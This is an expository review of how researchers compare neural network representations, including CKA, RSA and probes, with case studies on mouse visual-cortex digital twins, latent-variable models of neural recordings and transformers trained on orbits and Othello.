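Researchers compare the representations of two networks by running both on the same inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then correlates the networks' similarity matrices, which record how similar each network's responses are for every pair of inputs. The networks can have different numbers of units, and one can be a brain.

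Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two centred similarity matrices. Let X and Y be the two networks' activity, with one row per input, one column per unit and each unit's average subtracted. The usual linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of the squared entries.

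Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of each network's units such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers average the correlations. To calculate the Procrustes distance, researchers centre both sets of patterns, scale them to the same overall size, rotate or reflect one set to fit the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference. Linear predictivity is the accuracy of a linear regression that predicts one network's units from the other's.

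| Measure | Changes to the activity that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| RSA (with centred inner products), CKA, Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, a shift, or enlarging everything equally |
| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear change to either network |
| Linear predictivity | Any invertible linear change to the network used as the predictor |

Networks A and B differ by a reflection and an enlargement, so their CKA should be 1. The covariances between A's units and B's are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 4. The two networks' own covariance matrices have Frobenius norms √2 and √8, whose product is also 4. CKA is the ratio of that sum to that product, which is 1.

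The measures differ on the other pairs. In the next table, the Procrustes score is 1 minus the distance, and C's silent unit counts as a canonical correlation of 0.

| Pair | CKA | Procrustes score | Mean canonical correlation | Variance explained by a linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in both directions |
| A and D | 0.71 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 in both directions |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 1 for C from A, 0.5 for A from C |
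| C and D | 0.99995 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 for C from D, 0.99 for D from C |

D is equivalent to A under canonical correlation but nearly identical to C under CKA. A probe can recover x₁ − x₂ from D but not at all from C, even though the CKA between them is 0.99995, so a high score does not guarantee that a probe can recover the same information from both representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that CKA resembles canonical correlation with each direction weighted by its variance. The second direction in D has too little variance to affect the score noticeably.

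High linear predictivity can also be misleading. The fit from C explains 99% of D's variance because nearly all of that variance lies in one direction, which C also has. Predictivity can be high simply because the target has few strong dimensions or the predictor has many.

Kornblith and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If a network's activity for n inputs has n independent dimensions, an invertible linear change can turn it into the activity of any other such network. A measure unaffected by such changes therefore gives all these networks the same score. Researchers can guard against this by testing the fit on new inputs, but a predictor with more dimensions may still have an advantage.

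### Testing the measures

Kornblith and colleagues argue that the scale of each direction matters, because gradient descent learns from strong directions first. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and several versions of canonical correlation between 1.4% and 15.1%. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well.

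CKA also agreed with probes in a network eight times deeper than the original. By CKA, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

But the copies were similar mainly in their strongest directions. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, they shared only about ten dimensions, as many as there were classes. The remaining dimensions could differ a lot without lowering CKA much.

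Finding the same layer in two copies of a network is a fairly narrow test of a similarity measure. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that a measure rates as similar also behave similarly. They trained a linear readout on the activity of each of 19 vision networks, some of them untrained, for 20 sets of images. They then compared the networks' answers, including which images each network got wrong and what wrong answers it gave.

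| Measure | Correlation with similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 |

Different measures of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.85 with each other, compared with only 0.58 for measures of representation. The choice of representational measure can therefore easily change which networks look alike.

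Canonical correlation came last even though a readout can undo any invertible linear change. This is probably because a readout trained on limited data relies on strong directions, as a probe does when there is noise.

The ranking may partly reflect the inclusion of untrained networks. Bo and colleagues used d′ to quantify how well each measure separated trained from untrained networks. Here d′ is the difference between average within-group and between-group similarity, in standard deviations. Procrustes distance had a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for canonical correlation and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Untrained networks behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure could do well in the main test largely by telling the two apart. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine finer differences, such as those between starting weights.

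*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead tested similarity measures against known differences in architecture and training. It compared 35 vision networks, all trained on the same collection of images. A good measure should rate networks from the same family as more similar than networks from different families. RSA separated the families best (d′ = 3.95), followed by CKA (3.91) and soft matching, which pairs up individual units (3.59). Linear predictivity separated them less well, and it was also worse at telling apart ten regions of the human visual cortex in brain scans of four people.

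These two standards can conflict. In Bo and colleagues' study, behavioural measures barely distinguished one architecture from another, and the best had a d′ of only 0.61. A measure that separates architectures well therefore reflects many differences that have little effect on behaviour. This makes it worse for predicting behaviour but better for finding differences that test scores miss.

Wu and colleagues also combined several measures into one, which separated the families more sharply than any single measure did. The combined measure is useful for sorting models but harder to interpret, because it no longer corresponds to a definite set of changes that leave the score the same.

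### When the stimuli are to blame

A high similarity score can come from the choice of images. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten classes, and others on copies of the photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. The classifiers trained with the pixel had learned to rely on it, because their accuracy on new photographs was perfect when the pixel was present and near chance when it was absent.

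In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that classes with similar activity in the ordinary network had pixels close together. On photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the similarities in the ordinary network, or when they placed similar classes' pixels far apart.

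They repeated the experiment with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' similarity matrix as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

One could object that the researchers arranged the positions to produce this result, but they reply that something similar can happen in ordinary datasets. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane or a ship. A system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to texture may therefore have similar tables of similarities. This seems plausible, although how often it affects published comparisons depends on the images used.

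Testing the networks on images without the pixel exposed the shortcut. The accuracy of the networks that relied on the pixel collapsed, and so did their similarity to the ordinary network. Researchers who suspect a particular confound can run a similar test by choosing images in which, for example, shape and texture vary independently.

A low score needs care too, since two networks with very different similarity matrices can still compute the same function.

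### Language models with similar benchmark scores

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured the geometry of eight open language models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on 100 texts and calculated the participation ratio of its last layer. They also calculated the effective rank, another estimate of the number of dimensions:

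effective rank = exp(−Σpₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th eigenvalue's share of the total variance. It is 2 for networks A and B, 1 for C and about 1.06 for D. They divided both measures by the number of available dimensions, so that models of different widths would be comparable. Their third measure, the entropy floor, was the lowest average uncertainty about the next token that a model reached as the text grew longer.

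Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored about the same on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activity was much more concentrated in a few dimensions. LLaMA-3B and LLaMA-8B differed by 0.2 percentage points on an instruction-following test, but the smaller model had a higher entropy floor and spread its activity over more dimensions. Across the eight models, all nine correlations between the three measures and three benchmarks were negative, ranging from about −0.32 to −0.75. Only one was statistically significant, which is not surprising with so few models.

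Model size explains some of these differences. The correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was −0.85 for the entropy floor, −0.51 for the participation ratio and −0.41 for the effective rank. The two LLaMA models differ in the direction this trend predicts, so size may explain most of their contrast. Mistral-7B, however, has a higher participation ratio than the smaller Qwen-3B, which is the opposite of the trend. LLaMA-3B and Qwen-3B are roughly the same size and had comparable accuracy, but they still differed in entropy and spread.

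Size alone therefore doesn't fully explain the differences in geometry, but architecture and training could explain the rest. The three families differ in both, and the study includes no two models that differ only in random seed. It shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in geometry, but not whether one training procedure would produce this variety, or how much the measurements add once one knows a model's size and family.

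Chakraborty and colleagues also interpret the contrasts as different reasoning strategies. A difference in participation ratio is not enough to show this, because B and D compute the same sum from the same two variables but have ratios of 2 and 1.02. The paper's results give another reason for caution. In the middle layers of all eight models, nearly all the variance lay in a single direction. Those layers must still carry the information later layers need to predict the next token, so most of it must be in directions with very little variance.

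The measurements were fairly stable if the procedure stayed the same. Rankings based on 100 texts almost matched those based on 1,000, but for the participation ratio, rankings based on ten texts were unrelated to them. The researchers used each model's highest effective rank over texts of different lengths, and using the lowest instead tended to reverse the order of the models.

They also tested whether the measurements predict performance on other tasks. Models with a lower entropy floor did better on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common falsehoods, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The correlation shrank to −0.29 after they controlled for model size, so the original correlation may mostly reflect larger models doing better.

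The results for dimensionality were more robust. On a task of continuing patterns such as DYDYDY, models with more concentrated activity scored higher even after controlling for size, with correlations of −0.90 for the participation ratio and −0.82 for the effective rank. But the researchers designed this task with those measures in mind. On an established test of completing sequences of brackets, the correlation with effective rank after the same control was −0.55, which was not significant. Five of the eight models are also from the Qwen family, and controlling for size does not remove differences between families. Training several copies of one architecture to the same score and comparing their geometry would be a more direct test.

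## Eight models of mouse visual cortex compared in three ways

Lima and colleagues applied linear probes, tuning curves and a measure of population geometry to the same group of models, which are digital twins of mouse primary visual cortex (V1). The models were all trained on the same recordings with the same objective, so any differences between them must come from their architectures or random seeds.

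### What digital twins are for

Neuroscientists use digital twins as stand-ins for animals. Andreas Tolias, senior author of the work on one such model, said in a Stanford Medicine (2025) article that an accurate model lets researchers run many more experiments and then test the most promising ones in a real brain.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed mice 5,100 natural images and trained a twin overnight on the recorded responses. For each neuron, they used the twin to design the image that should excite it most. They also designed 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of that maximum response. The next day, they showed the images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response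 to the best image. Many neurons responded strongly when one part of their field of view contained a fixed pattern and another part contained any piece of a certain texture. Random images would rarely have revealed this, because when the researchers ran the twin on 41 million pieces of natural images, only 0.006% reached the 85% level.

A twin can also replace routine measurements. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* compares preferred orientations in a twin with those in about 30,000 real neurons. For the 11% of neurons with the sharpest tuning, the median difference was 4°, although the twin was trained only on natural videos.

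These checks all concern the twin's outputs, as does another by Karantzas and colleagues. They took the images that one set of models predicted would excite a neuron most and least, and ran them through independently trained models. The second set's predictions put the images at the same extremes. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model, though the researchers acknowledge that they still rely mostly on predictions rather than direct experiments. But models with different hidden activity could pass the same check.

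Hidden activity matters for other uses, such as "functional barcodes", the 512 readout weights that connect a neuron to the twin's hidden units. A classifier using only these weights predicted which of four visual areas a neuron came from with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11 cell types, accuracy was 32%, compared with 9% for guessing.

An invertible change to the hidden units could alter these weights without affecting any prediction. A classifier could adapt to the new barcodes, but neurons that had similar barcodes before the change might not have similar barcodes after it.

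### Twenty-four twins

Lima and colleagues used recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. Each training example pairs five greyscale video frames, 48 milliseconds apart, with the activity of the V1 neurons in the next time step. A visual encoder turns each frame into 108 numbers. A recurrent layer then combines the five frames into the 512 hidden units that each mouse's readout uses.

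The architectures differ only in their encoders. One encoder is a small convolutional network that Xu and colleagues (2023) had built for twins of freely moving mice, and the other seven are standard image-recognition networks with small changes to their inputs and outputs. The researchers trained each architecture with three random seeds, producing 24 twins.

They then froze the twins and trained linear probes on three tasks not used in the twins' training. In the orientation task, the probe had to sort gratings into eight ranges of orientation, so guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. The test gratings differed from the probe's training gratings in spatial frequency, contrast, noise and blur. In the contrast task, the probe had to detect whether a small striped patch had flashed on a noisy background. In the motion task, it had to tell which of two directions a cloud of dots was moving in when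 only some of the dots moved together. Contrast and motion scores are averaged over easy and hard versions of each task, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Encoder | Prediction of neurons (correlation) | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Xu and colleagues' network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
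| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

The held-out score is informative about the representation. Across the eight architectures, it correlated with the probe's score at 0.79 for orientation, 0.88 for contrast and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not quite significant (p = 0.06). For example, SqueezeNet predicts neurons better than ShuffleNet and also does better on all three probes.

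But models with similar held-out scores can have different representations. SqueezeNet and Xu and colleagues' network score 0.533 and 0.527 at predicting neurons, and 0.906 and 0.908 on contrast. On orientation, however, SqueezeNet scores 0.614 and Xu and colleagues' network scores 0.776. The correlation of 0.79 between held-out score and orientation accuracy leaves room for such gaps, because the held-out score accounts for about 62% of the variance in orientation accuracy between architectures.

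This near-tie is based on six training runs, and SqueezeNet's orientation accuracy varied a lot between them (standard deviation 0.091). A t-test on the difference gives a p-value of about 0.08.

AlexNet and RegNet are a better example, with held-out scores of 0.458 and 0.461. RegNet is ahead by 0.196 on orientation (p ≈ 0.04), while AlexNet is ahead by 0.039 on motion (p ≈ 0.01), where results varied little between seeds. AlexNet also has the higher average on contrast. Because each model leads on at least one task, no single score could rank the two correctly on all of them.

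### Tuning and geometry

The researchers measured tuning at the encoder's 108 outputs. The typical unit had moderate orientation selectivity, with a global index of about 0.30, and preferred a low spatial frequency of about 0.084 cycles per degree. Both values are broadly compatible with those of real V1 neurons, but the researchers treat this comparison only as a rough reference.

The strongest correlation between a tuning property and a probe score was 0.83, between C₅₀ (the contrast at which a unit reaches half of its full response) and the contrast score. Twins whose units had a higher C₅₀ tended to be better at detecting the patch, which is surprising because units with a low C₅₀ respond more to faint patterns. Perhaps units that level off at low contrast respond almost as much to the noisy background as to the patch.

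Orientation selectivity correlated only weakly (0.31) with the orientation probe's results. This is less surprising, since a probe can combine many weakly tuned units.

To compare geometry, the researchers ran 5,000 video clips through each twin and measured α, the rate at which variance falls from one principal component of the recurrent layer to the next. Its correlation with the held-out score was −0.81, so better predictors spread their activity over more dimensions. Variance fell faster in every twin than in the mouse, where earlier work had put α close to 1. The better predictors were therefore closer to the mouse.

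The comparison with the mouse is loose, though. The recordings behind that value used photographs instead of videos. Lima and colleagues also fitted α to components 20 to 200, and for that range Pospisil and Pillow's revised exponent of about 1.2 may be a better target.

They also gave every hidden unit the same variance before calculating α. This prevents a few very active units from dominating the result, but it can hide differences that affect a probe. In network D, this rescaling would scale up the faint second unit until D had the same eigenvalues as B.

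### How much eight architectures can show

With only eight models, the correlations are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Much of the trend depends on ShuffleNet, which predicts neurons much less accurately than the others. Without it, the correlations with the held-out score become 0.68 for orientation, 0.71 for contrast and 0.75 for motion. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers call the relationships descriptive trends within one family of models.

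Some of the p-values for tuning are too low. They come from a regression on all 24 twins, with a correction for the fact that the three copies of each architecture are not independent, and such corrections tend to be unreliable with only eight architectures. For the correlation of 0.31 between orientation selectivity and the orientation probe, the regression gave p = 0.053, while an ordinary test on the eight architecture averages gives about 0.46. The results for C₅₀ and α are better supported, with p-values of roughly 0.01 and 0.015 on the ordinary test.

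The measurements also come from two different layers, which complicates the comparison. The orientation probe and all the tuning curves use the encoder's outputs, while the contrast and motion probes and α use the recurrent layer. SqueezeNet and Xu and colleagues' network match on contrast but differ on orientation, and the change of layer could explain that pattern as well as the change of variable. The recurrent layer can't restore information that the encoder has lost, but it can make information readable to a linear probe that would miss it in the encoder. The two twins might therefore be closer on orientation in the recurrent layer, from which the readout makes its predictions. Running every probe on both layers would show whether they are.

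The probes for orientation and contrast also received the activity at its original scale, whereas the researchers standardised it for the motion probes, which otherwise did not reliably converge. If one encoder's outputs are smaller or more unevenly scaled than another's, its orientation probe may have learned less from the same training, even if both encoders represent orientation equally well. But differences in width or amount of data can't explain the gap, because every encoder has 108 outputs and every probe had the same stimuli.

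The appendix describes the stimuli and probes in detail, but neither it nor the main text includes a baseline from untrained copies of the models or from the raw images. The missing raw-image baseline matters less for orientation. The gratings' stripes could start at any position, so the images for each orientation average to the same uniform grey. A linear probe on the pixels should therefore do no better than guessing, so something in the network must make orientation linearly decodable.

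However, this could be due to the architecture rather than training. Untrained networks have done nearly as well as trained ones in other probing studies, and Lima and colleagues' results can't rule this out here. We therefore don't know how much of the 0.776 comes from learning to predict neurons, although the paper describes the representations as emerging from that objective. Architecture could also explain the correlations, because one that preserves more detail even with random weights could do better both at predicting neurons and on the probes. Probing an untrained copy of each twin would separate the effects of architecture and training.

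The comparisons between twins with nearly equal scores don't depend on this baseline. The AlexNet and RegNet twins have nearly the same held-out score but different probe results, whether that difference comes from training or from architecture.

Twins with nearly tied held-out scores may still compute different functions, because the score is an average over neurons and time. If SqueezeNet and Xu and colleagues' network predict different responses to gratings, their outputs would reveal a difference without any probe. If they predict the same responses, the difference must be internal. Comparing the two twins' predicted responses to the probe stimuli would show which is the case, and Lima and colleagues suggest a related study of which neurons and stimuli each twin gets wrong.

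They also did not intervene on the hidden activity, so we don't know whether the twins use the variables that the probes recover. SqueezeNet predicts neurons slightly better than Xu and colleagues' network, even though orientation is much less readable from SqueezeNet. Either the additional orientation information in Xu and colleagues' network does little for its held-out score, or SqueezeNet uses orientation in a form that a linear probe misses. One could test this by removing the directions in each twin's hidden activity that carry orientation, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammar in BERT, and checking which neurons the twin then predicts worse.

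### Accurate neurons, inaccurate populations

The geometry of a twin's predicted responses can be wrong even when the twin predicts single neurons about as well as comparable models do. In *Beyond Single Neurons*, Liscai, Luconi and colleagues (2025) trained a twin on recordings of more than 75,000 neurons from several areas of one mouse's visual cortex. They then showed it the photographs from the original experiment on geometry in V1, where α had been 1.04. In the twin's predicted responses α was 0.82, which is too low for a smooth code.

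A wrong α, unlike a difference in hidden activity, means that the twin computes the wrong function. If the twin predicted every neuron's response to every image perfectly, the geometry of its predictions would also be right. The held-out score may not reveal this error because it measures accuracy one neuron at a time.

Suppose 1,000 neurons have equal variance and an α of exactly 1, and each neuron's predictions contain an independent error with a tenth of that variance. The predictions would still correlate at 0.95 with the true responses. But the errors add the same amount to every eigenvalue, which changes the small ones most in proportion, so α, measured from the 10th to the 500th eigenvalue, would fall to about 0.92. Real twins are much less accurate. In Liscai and colleagues' twin, the median correlation was between 0.47 and 0.58, even after allowing for noise in the recordings.

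Improving the predictions did not correct the geometry. When Liscai and colleagues trained only on the most reliable half of the neurons, the correlation with average responses rose by 37%, but the spectrum stayed the same. Using a different dataset raised the correlation by 54% without improving α, and a transformer had the same problem. Training the twin to match the correlations between neurons, instead of each neuron's activity, raised α to 0.93 but made the predictions for single neurons much worse.

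Dropout worked better. When it silenced 40% of the units, α rose to 1.06, close to the mouse's value, and the code became smooth for every type of image tested except gratings. But accuracy for single neurons fell as the dropout rate increased. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the training videos also moved α towards the mouse's value, again with some loss of accuracy. Anyone who chose among these twins by held-out score would therefore have picked one with the wrong geometry.

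In both studies, α tended to be lower in the more accurate models, but only Lima and colleagues found that better predictors were closer to the mouse. Their models' hidden layers started above the mouse's value, so a lower α brought them closer to it. Liscai and colleagues' outputs were already below that value, so a lower α took them further away. Hidden layers and outputs can differ in this way because a readout can amplify hidden directions that have little variance. The studies also used different architectures, recordings and images, so comparing them doesn't show how α changes between the hidden layer and the output of any one twin.

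Geometry also affected what the twins implied about the rest of the visual cortex. In mice, a linear classifier identifies objects best from activity in area AL, followed by LM, V1 and RL. In the original twin, the classifier did about equally well with all four areas. In the twins with an α above 1, LM, V1 and RL were in the right order, but AL came last instead of first.

All the areas in these twins shared the same final hidden layer. In a follow-up, *Anatomically inspired digital twins capture hierarchical object representations in visual cortex*, Luconi, Liscai and colleagues (2025) connected each area's readout to a different depth of the network to mirror the order of the areas in the cortex. This improved the twin's account of how object representations change from area to area, and worked better than changing the regularisation or the loss function.

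## Learning new outputs from little data as a test of the representation

Researchers can test a representation by giving a trained model a few examples of a new output and measuring how well it predicts that output for new inputs. They either freeze the hidden layers and fit a new readout, or fine-tune the model by continuing to train all its weights on the new examples. Both methods give an ordinary prediction score that depends on how the hidden activity is organised. Probes, tuning curves and geometric measures don't directly show how easily a model could learn something new.

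Irrelevant activity makes a new output harder to learn when data are scarce. Suppose one network has a single hidden unit that computes x₁ + x₂. Another has the same unit and nine more that carry unrelated random signals, which its readout ignores. Both output the sum perfectly. We then use linear regression to fit each network a new readout for an output that equals the sum plus random noise. With 20 examples and normally distributed activity, the expected error is 6% above the minimum for the small network and 111% above it for the large one. With 1,000 examples, the excess is only 0.1% and 1%. Researchers want to measure this effect when they test learning from little data, although it is a nuisance when they compare probes across models.

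### Students with extra states

Neuroscientists often explain recordings from many neurons with a latent-variable model, in which a smaller hidden state changes over time and drives the neurons. They usually test such a model by co-smoothing, where the model infers the hidden state from one group of neurons and uses it to predict the firing of another group in the same trial. The score is the log-likelihood of these predictions relative to that of always predicting each neuron's average rate. In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) tested whether a high score means a model has found the right hidden states.

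They needed data whose true states they knew, so they generated it with a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them with fixed probabilities. This "teacher" model had four states and nearly always visited them in the same repeating order. Each state set a firing probability for each simulated neuron. They then fitted 400 "student" models, each with 4 to 15 states, to 2,000 trials of this data, and all of them had high co-smoothing scores.

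Dabholkar and Barak then tried to predict the teacher's states from each student's, and each student's states from the teacher's. They could recover the teacher's states from every student about equally well, and the small differences closely followed the co-smoothing score. Their accuracy in the other direction varied widely and had little to do with the score. A high score therefore ensured that a student contained the true states, but the student could contain others as well. Networks A and C, which both add two inputs, have the same one-sided relation.

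One student has ten states but spends nearly all its time in a cycle of four, like the teacher. Another has eight states and also contains the cycle, but it often starts a trial outside the cycle and joins it later, and it sometimes leaves. It still predicts well because the firing probabilities of its extra states match those of the true states. A neuroscientist who relied on this student would describe dynamics that the recorded system doesn't have.

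### Why a few trials expose them

Dabholkar and Barak propose few-shot co-smoothing as a remedy. They freeze the model and fit a new readout for a third group of neurons using only k trials, then score its predictions on test trials. With so few trials, the score depends on which ones are used, so they repeat the procedure with different sets of k trials and average the scores.

A case with two time steps shows why this works. Suppose a neuron fires with the same probability p at both steps, and two students have two states each. The good student assigns each state probability 0.5 at both steps. The bad student is always in state 1 at the first step and state 2 at the second, so it splits one real state into two. Let C₁ and C₂ be the numbers of trials, out of k, in which the neuron fires at the first and second steps.

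| Student | Estimate of p | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good | (C₁ + C₂)/2k at both steps | p(1 − p)/2k |
| Bad | C₁/k at the first step, C₂/k at the second | p(1 − p)/k |

Both students' estimates are right on average, but the bad student's have twice the variance. Because it splits one state into two, its readout has to learn two numbers from k observations each, while the good student's readout learns one number from all 2k. If p is 0.3 and k is 6, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.13 for the good student and 0.19 for the bad one.

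Over the two steps, these errors reduce the expected log-likelihood by about 1/(2k) for the good student and 1/k for the bad one. The gap is about 0.083 with 6 trials but only 0.0005 with 1,000. Ordinary co-smoothing fits its readout to all the training trials, so it barely detects the split.

When hidden activity is continuous, the strength of the extra activity can matter too. Dabholkar and Barak analysed a linear readout for a signal of variance 1 hidden among many irrelevant dimensions. With twice as many dimensions as trials and no noise in the output, the expected squared error is about 0.5 if each irrelevant dimension has the same variance as the signal, but only 0.0002 if each has a hundredth of that variance. Once there are more trials than dimensions, the strength of the irrelevant activity no longer affects the error in this analysis.

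Among students whose co-smoothing scores were no more than 0.001 below the teacher's, the 6-shot score clearly separated those with little extra content from those with a lot. Making the ordinary test harder, by having students infer their states from fewer neurons, lowered scores but still did not distinguish good students from bad ones. Results were similar for linear models with continuous states and 10 trials. Dabholkar and Barak recommend using the few-shot score alongside the ordinary one, because a model must contain the true states as well as having little extra content.

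One weakness is that k was set to 6 because that value gave the best correlation with the known truth, and nobody can choose k that way for a real brain.

### Recordings from monkeys

Dabholkar and Barak also tested the method on recordings of 182 neurons from monkeys solving a maze task. They trained many models of two leading types, LFADS (which uses recurrent networks) and STNDT (a transformer), and kept those with co-smoothing scores close to the best.

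Here they had no teacher to compare with, so they compared the models with one another. If every good model contains the true states plus some extras of its own, the model with the fewest extras should be the easiest to predict from the others. For each model, they used linear regression to predict its hidden states from those of each of the other models, and averaged the errors. In the hidden Markov students, this average was a good guide to the true amount of extra content.

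For both types of model, the few-shot score was higher when this average error was lower, but the ordinary score was unrelated to it. The LFADS models with the least and most extra content by this measure had almost the same ordinary scores, 0.3647 and 0.3643.

This is encouraging but less conclusive than the simulations. Comparing models with one another can't detect an extra feature that they all share, and separately trained recurrent networks can be very alike. The results from LFADS and STNDT models largely agreed on which models had the most extra content, which helps because the two architectures are so different. But Dabholkar and Barak had to use 128 trials, because with 32 or fewer the new readouts did worse than predicting each neuron's average rate. They chose this number, and the strength of the regularisation, partly because these choices spread out the models' scores. They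 also used only one set of recordings, and fitted the new readouts to neurons that the models had already learned to predict, to keep their scores comparable with an existing benchmark.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Fine-tuning a whole model is a less controlled test, because the hidden layers change along with the readout. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to test whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained the transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that every planet stays where it is.

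Johannes Kepler could also predict the positions of planets very accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had taken the same step from orbits to gravitation should quickly learn to output forces. They gave the model the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the planets in our solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

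They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't contain the distance. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases its predictions on the most similar known examples. From this method's predictions, the search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

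This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned transformer predicts forces badly, but weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion that it behaves as if it has a different law for each sample. Each of the five formulas describes the same fine-tuned network at a different set of 1,000 points. If no short formula fits the network's predictions well, the search could return a different formula for each set even though the network computes a single function. The control shows that the search works on accurate predictions, but it doesn't show that the search gives stable results on poor ones.

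### The inductive bias probe

Force is one of many outputs that depend on a planet's state. To test how a model generalises across such outputs, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. It requires a proposed world model, a rule φ that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, for example, an input is a list of moves and its state is the resulting board. A model that generalises by state should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, even if the output is new.

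In the simplest version, the researchers create 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset they assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random, and each example gets the value of its state. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset and collect its predictions, m(x), for other inputs. If a state never appeared in the examples, no prediction for it is right or wrong. They therefore compare predictions with each other:

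R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether a model gives the same prediction to inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different predictions to inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a model that always predicts 1 has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while a model that guesses separately for every input has an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

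The orbit experiments used outputs that were linear functions of the planets' state and compared the transformer with a predictor that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states. Training it on simpler systems of two bodies with comparable masses didn't help.

The probe has an advantage over a linear probe because its result depends only on whether two inputs share a state, not on how the model encodes that state. A linear probe's result can depend on the choice of labels, as it did for the Othello board.

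### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a "lattice", a line of up to five positions. On the lattice, the input is a list of steps (left, right or stay) and the state is the current position. They tested five kinds of network, including the recurrent LSTM and the newer Mamba designs. After training to predict the next move, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the five-position lattice and at least 99% in Othello. The table compares these networks with copies that the researchers fine-tuned from random weights.

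| Network | Lattice R-IB, untrained → trained | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

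Training on the lattice made all the networks better at respecting states, though scores were lower with five positions than with two. In Othello, training lowered D-IB in every network. The trained transformer was no better than its untrained copy at respecting boards and clearly worse at distinguishing them.

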